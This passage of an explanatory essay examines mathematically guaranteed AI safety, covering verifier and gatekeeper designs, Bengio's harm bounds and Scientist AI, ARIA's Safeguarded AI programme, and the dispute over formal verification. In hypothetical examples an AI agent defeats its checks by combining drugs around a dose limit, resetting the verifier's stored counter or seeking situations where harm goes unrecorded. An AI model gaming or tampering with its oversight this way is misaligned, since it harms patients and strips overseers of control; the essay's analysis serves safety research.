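The pump's specification is one inequality about one quantity. Suppose a developer instead wants a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on the user's health, money, family and luck, so the world model would have to include all of these. The developer could require only that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm, for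 example when a doctor tells a patient a painful truth.

Even in the hospital, the 10 mg limit is a stand-in for what the doctors want, which is to keep the patient breathing. If the network also controls a sedative, it could keep the painkiller below 10 mg and still stop the patient's breathing by combining the two drugs. Such a stand-in may work well until a machine starts optimising around it. Dalrymple's group conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning.

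The specification also needs a baseline for judging harm. A pump that gives nothing never exceeds the 10 mg limit, but it leaves the patient in agony. If untreated pain counts as harm, somebody has to decide how much risk to the patient's breathing is acceptable to relieve it. That decision means weighing the patient's preferences against each other, which a proof of safety was supposed to avoid.

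Some specifications are easier to write when they cover the whole system. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but "the car never hits anything" can be defined using only positions and speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrow properties that engineers could prove fairly soon, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that an AI chip works only in one place.

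### Limiting harm when nobody knows which model is right

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how a verifier could work when there are many plausible world models, which they call theories. Their verifier would estimate the risk of each action as it comes up and block any that is too dangerous.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software update on the hospital's pumps. For each of three theories, the verifier multiplies the theory's probability by the chance of harm if the theory is true.

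| Theory | Chance of harm | Probability early on | Product | Probability with more data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update works | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% | 99% | 0.099% |
| It slows down older pumps | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.018% |
| It disables the alarms | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The verifier picks the theory with the largest product and treats that theory's chance of harm as an upper limit. Early on, the limit is 50%, so the verifier blocks the update. With more data, the limit falls to 0.1%.

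This provably works eventually, because with enough data the true theory becomes the most probable one. From then on, the theory that the verifier picks is no more probable than the true theory, but its probability times its chance of harm is at least as large. Its chance of harm must therefore be at least as large as the true theory's, so the limit is never too low.

But the table doesn't show whether the verifier has enough data. If the update disables the alarms but the data so far are misleading, the verifier could arrive at the probabilities on the right and report a limit of 0.1% when the true chance of harm is 50%.

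The proof also assumes that the data are independent samples from one fixed source and that the true theory had a nonzero prior probability. The second assumption failed when the drinks company forgot about coffee. Bengio and colleagues derive other limits for data that aren't independent, but these generally hold only with some probability, and raising that probability loosens them. Developers don't have to write down a definition of harm to use the limits, but they need a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

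### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded in Montreal, is working on a predictor that could do this job. A very capable predictor might itself be dangerous, for example if it called a harmful action safe because the action would advance a goal of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI that is meant to prevent this.

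Before training, software rewrites most sources as records of what somebody said. "The pump is safe" becomes "the manufacturer claimed in its brochure that the pump is safe". The predictor then has to explain why the manufacturer said so, which should stop it from picking up the manufacturer's motives. Training compares its predictions only with this fixed dataset, and never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. Chatbot training does reward such effects when it favors answers that please the raters. If a system built around the predictor needs to act, separate code that people can inspect chooses the actions. This code withholds an output when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

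The main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a predictor that is still dangerous with this check in place. It covers harms that couldn't happen by luck, because they require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster needs 50 particular underestimates, and each has an independent 10% chance of arising in training. The chance of all 50 is 1 in 10⁵⁰, and nothing in training favours that combination, because training doesn't depend on consequences.

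If one mistaken belief could produce all 50 underestimates, however, the chance might be 10%. The theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and that training doesn't happen to concentrate on them. Bengio and colleagues argue for both assumptions, but the theorem doesn't prove them. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, which may differ from the truth. The paper states requirements for the software that rewrites the sources but doesn't supply a finished version.

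*AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one layer of a larger system. The predictor might forecast the effects of a proposed software patch, while independent verification and operational controls address other risks. This role seems right because the theorem is about misaligned goals, and hospitals also have to worry about ordinary errors.

### What happened to the plan

The largest attempt to build the three components is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in 2024 with two goals. One was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

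In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. This made a dedicated team seem much less valuable, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. The £18 million went to the tools for writing models and proofs instead. By the end of April 2026 he had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, according to ARIA (2026).

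The second goal has fared worse. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is offering £20 million for this work, according to its *Funding opportunities*, with three to six teams receiving about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the teams will build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each result. The round that opened in September 2026 closes on 31 October, so it has no results yet.

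The original plan was to prove things about what a powerful AI would do, whereas the new one uses AI to prove things about other software. This might limit the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack, but it doesn't limit what the AI itself does.

Other researchers still want guarantees about advanced AI itself. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They hope to do for AI safety what mathematicians did for cryptography, where precise definitions of security replaced a long cycle of breaking and patching codes. The analogy is encouraging but incomplete, because cryptographers could define a secure message without defining what is good for the person who sends it. The institute hasn't yet chosen the topics of its working groups.

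### Proofs written by AI

Finding proofs used to take the most effort. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. But when the American defence research agency DARPA used verified components, including seL4, in a helicopter, expert attackers couldn't break into them.

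AI has made proofs much easier to find. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which off-the-shelf models had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program met it. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

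A small program checks every step of such a proof and rejects it if the AI has made a mistake or tried to cheat, so nobody has to trust the AI that finds it. Dalrymple's group point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker.

The checker doesn't test whether the specification is good, though. A program that left every file unchanged would also return the original every time, so the zlib theorem alone doesn't show that the program compresses anything. That gap is easy to spot in a specification for a compression library, but a similar one would be much harder to spot in a specification of harm.

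### When a proof carries over to the world

In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that a proof about the real world needs axioms that are true in the real world, or else it is a proof about an imaginary one. Engineers often use imaginary worlds. In Russell's example, an engineer may assume that a steel beam is perfectly rigid in order to calculate the forces on it. If those forces would bend a real beam only slightly, the calculation should still hold. A 10-metre beam that sags by 2 millimetres is close enough to rigid, but one that sags by 30 centimetres isn't. The engineer removes unrealistic assumptions until the rest are close enough to the truth, and then tests the result. Russell adds that a successful test doesn't prove that the design will work in other circumstances.

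This approach has a good record. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections probably helped too.

It works for bridges because engineers know how much a small error in an assumption can change the answer. Researchers often don't know this about models of people. In the kettle example, an error of 0.01 in Anna's discount led a robot to conclude that she should never make coffee.

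A planning system, unlike a bridge, may also search for mistakes in the engineer's calculations without anyone intending it. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerous but the world model rates it as safe and excellent. An engineer who tests a thousand random plans will almost certainly miss the error. A system that searches ten million plans for the best score will find about ten such plans, and it will choose one if nothing else scores as well.

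### Side channels

Russell's example of failed assumptions comes from cryptography. A proof that a code is secure usually assumes that the attacker sees only the encrypted messages. But real attackers can also use side-channel attacks, in which they measure how long a computer takes or how much power it uses and work out the key from that.

An electronic lock with a four-digit code shows how much this can matter. An attacker who learns only whether each guess is right or wrong may need 10,000 guesses. But if the lock compares the digits one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, a guess with the right first digit takes slightly longer to fail. The attacker can use these delays to find each digit separately, in at most 4 × 10 = 40 guesses. The figure of 10,000 is correct only if the lock reveals nothing except whether the guess is right.

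The security of home Wi-Fi failed in a similar way. When a phone joins a network that uses the WPA2 standard, the phone and the router exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could replay the third message and make the phone install the same key again. This reset the counter meant to make each packet's encryption different. The phone then encrypted two packets in the same way, so an attacker who could guess the contents of one could read the other. The attack didn't contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret and the proof didn't cover how often a phone might install it.

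### The machine is part of its environment

Most theorems about AI also treat the machine as separate from its environment, connected to it only by the observations it receives and the actions it takes. Russell points out that this is false. A real machine runs on chips that heat up, in a building with staff and a power supply, and its actions can change its own memory.

In the pump, for example, the verifier's figure m is stored in computer memory. If the network can write to that memory, it can reset m to 0 and get approval for another 10 mg. The proof doesn't cover this action, because in the world model the network can only propose doses. A network that picks doses for one pump is unlikely to find such a trick, but a general-purpose agent with access to the hospital's computers might.

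Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in their model. If the record of harm is accurate except in a few hard-to-reach situations, an agent whose goal is to get its actions approved has a reason to try to reach those situations, where it can do harm that won't be recorded.

Hardware creates the same kind of gap. A proof about software normally assumes that a stored number stays the same until a program changes it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In the best-known technique, Rowhammer, an attacker accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference changes bits in the neighbouring rows.

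### What a wrong model does to the numbers

Suppose a proof shows that an AI system causes serious harm with a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in some important way, and that harm is then 10% likely. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any such proof:

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001.

The total risk is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Improving the proof to 1 in 10 billion would make practically no difference. A backup system that prevented 99% of the harm after a model failure would bring the total down to about 1 in 100,000.

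In February 2026 Russell said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million per year, Mint reported. If the figures above are also yearly, the proof appears to meet the nuclear limit, but the real risk is about 10,000 times higher. To meet the limit without a better backup, the chance of a wrong model would have to be below one in a million. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million independent trials with no modelling errors.

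The chance that the model is wrong also grows over time, as the chance of failure did with Nayebi's repeated checks. If that chance is 0.1% a day, then under a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, the probability that a year-long guarantee holds in the real world is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. They suggest approving systems for limited periods and then checking them again.

Russell used the nuclear figure to criticise AI companies. He said that some of them publicly put the risk of human extinction at 10–20%, that engineers had privately told him 60 or 70%, and that the industry was therefore "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The percentages he quoted give a factor of only 1 to 7 million. They are also guesses with no time period attached, so they aren't really comparable with a yearly limit for a nuclear plant. But even if 10% were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a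 thousand times the nuclear limit.

### The dispute over formal verification

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, calls proofs the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Both later co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that people should be very sceptical that proofs will give strong guarantees against the major AI threats any time soon.

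Dickson's main objection is that a proof manipulates symbols according to complete rules, and the physical world doesn't come with such rules. For example, biologists can't write down axioms from which they could deduce how a new molecule would affect a patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the general worry that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

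The third reply is right and gives a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to support a limit like 1 in 10 million. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI could understand the world well enough to do great harm by one route before anybody understood it well enough to rule out every route.

Dickson also argues that a prover would need accurate data about the starting state of the world. Dalrymple's group largely accepts this. They write that even with a perfect understanding of physics, we couldn't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

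Tegmark and Omohundro can avoid part of the problem by proving narrower properties. One of their examples, which Dalrymple and colleagues repeat, is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers need only a list of sequences and the machine's design to prove that it refuses everything on the list, but proving that every sequence it accepts is harmless would require the biological knowledge that Dickson says is missing. The narrower guarantee would still make an attack harder, although someone might order harmless-looking fragments and join them elsewhere.

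For attacks on hardware, Tegmark and Omohundro propose building systems from simple parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, each with its own proof based on physics. If someone tampered with the parts, they would reveal it and erase their secret keys. This could stop Rowhammer if the proof for the memory covered electrical interference, but somebody has to think of each physical effect before a proof can include it. The buyer also has to know that a proof describes the machine that was delivered. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems, and inspectors may have to open the machine to check.

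The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do most of the work of writing verified programs, and the benchmark results and the zlib proof suggest that they were right about software. Those results don't resolve Dickson's main objection, because a hospital doesn't have the complete rules that a programming language has. Ammann, who is optimistic about AI-written proofs, still says that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".
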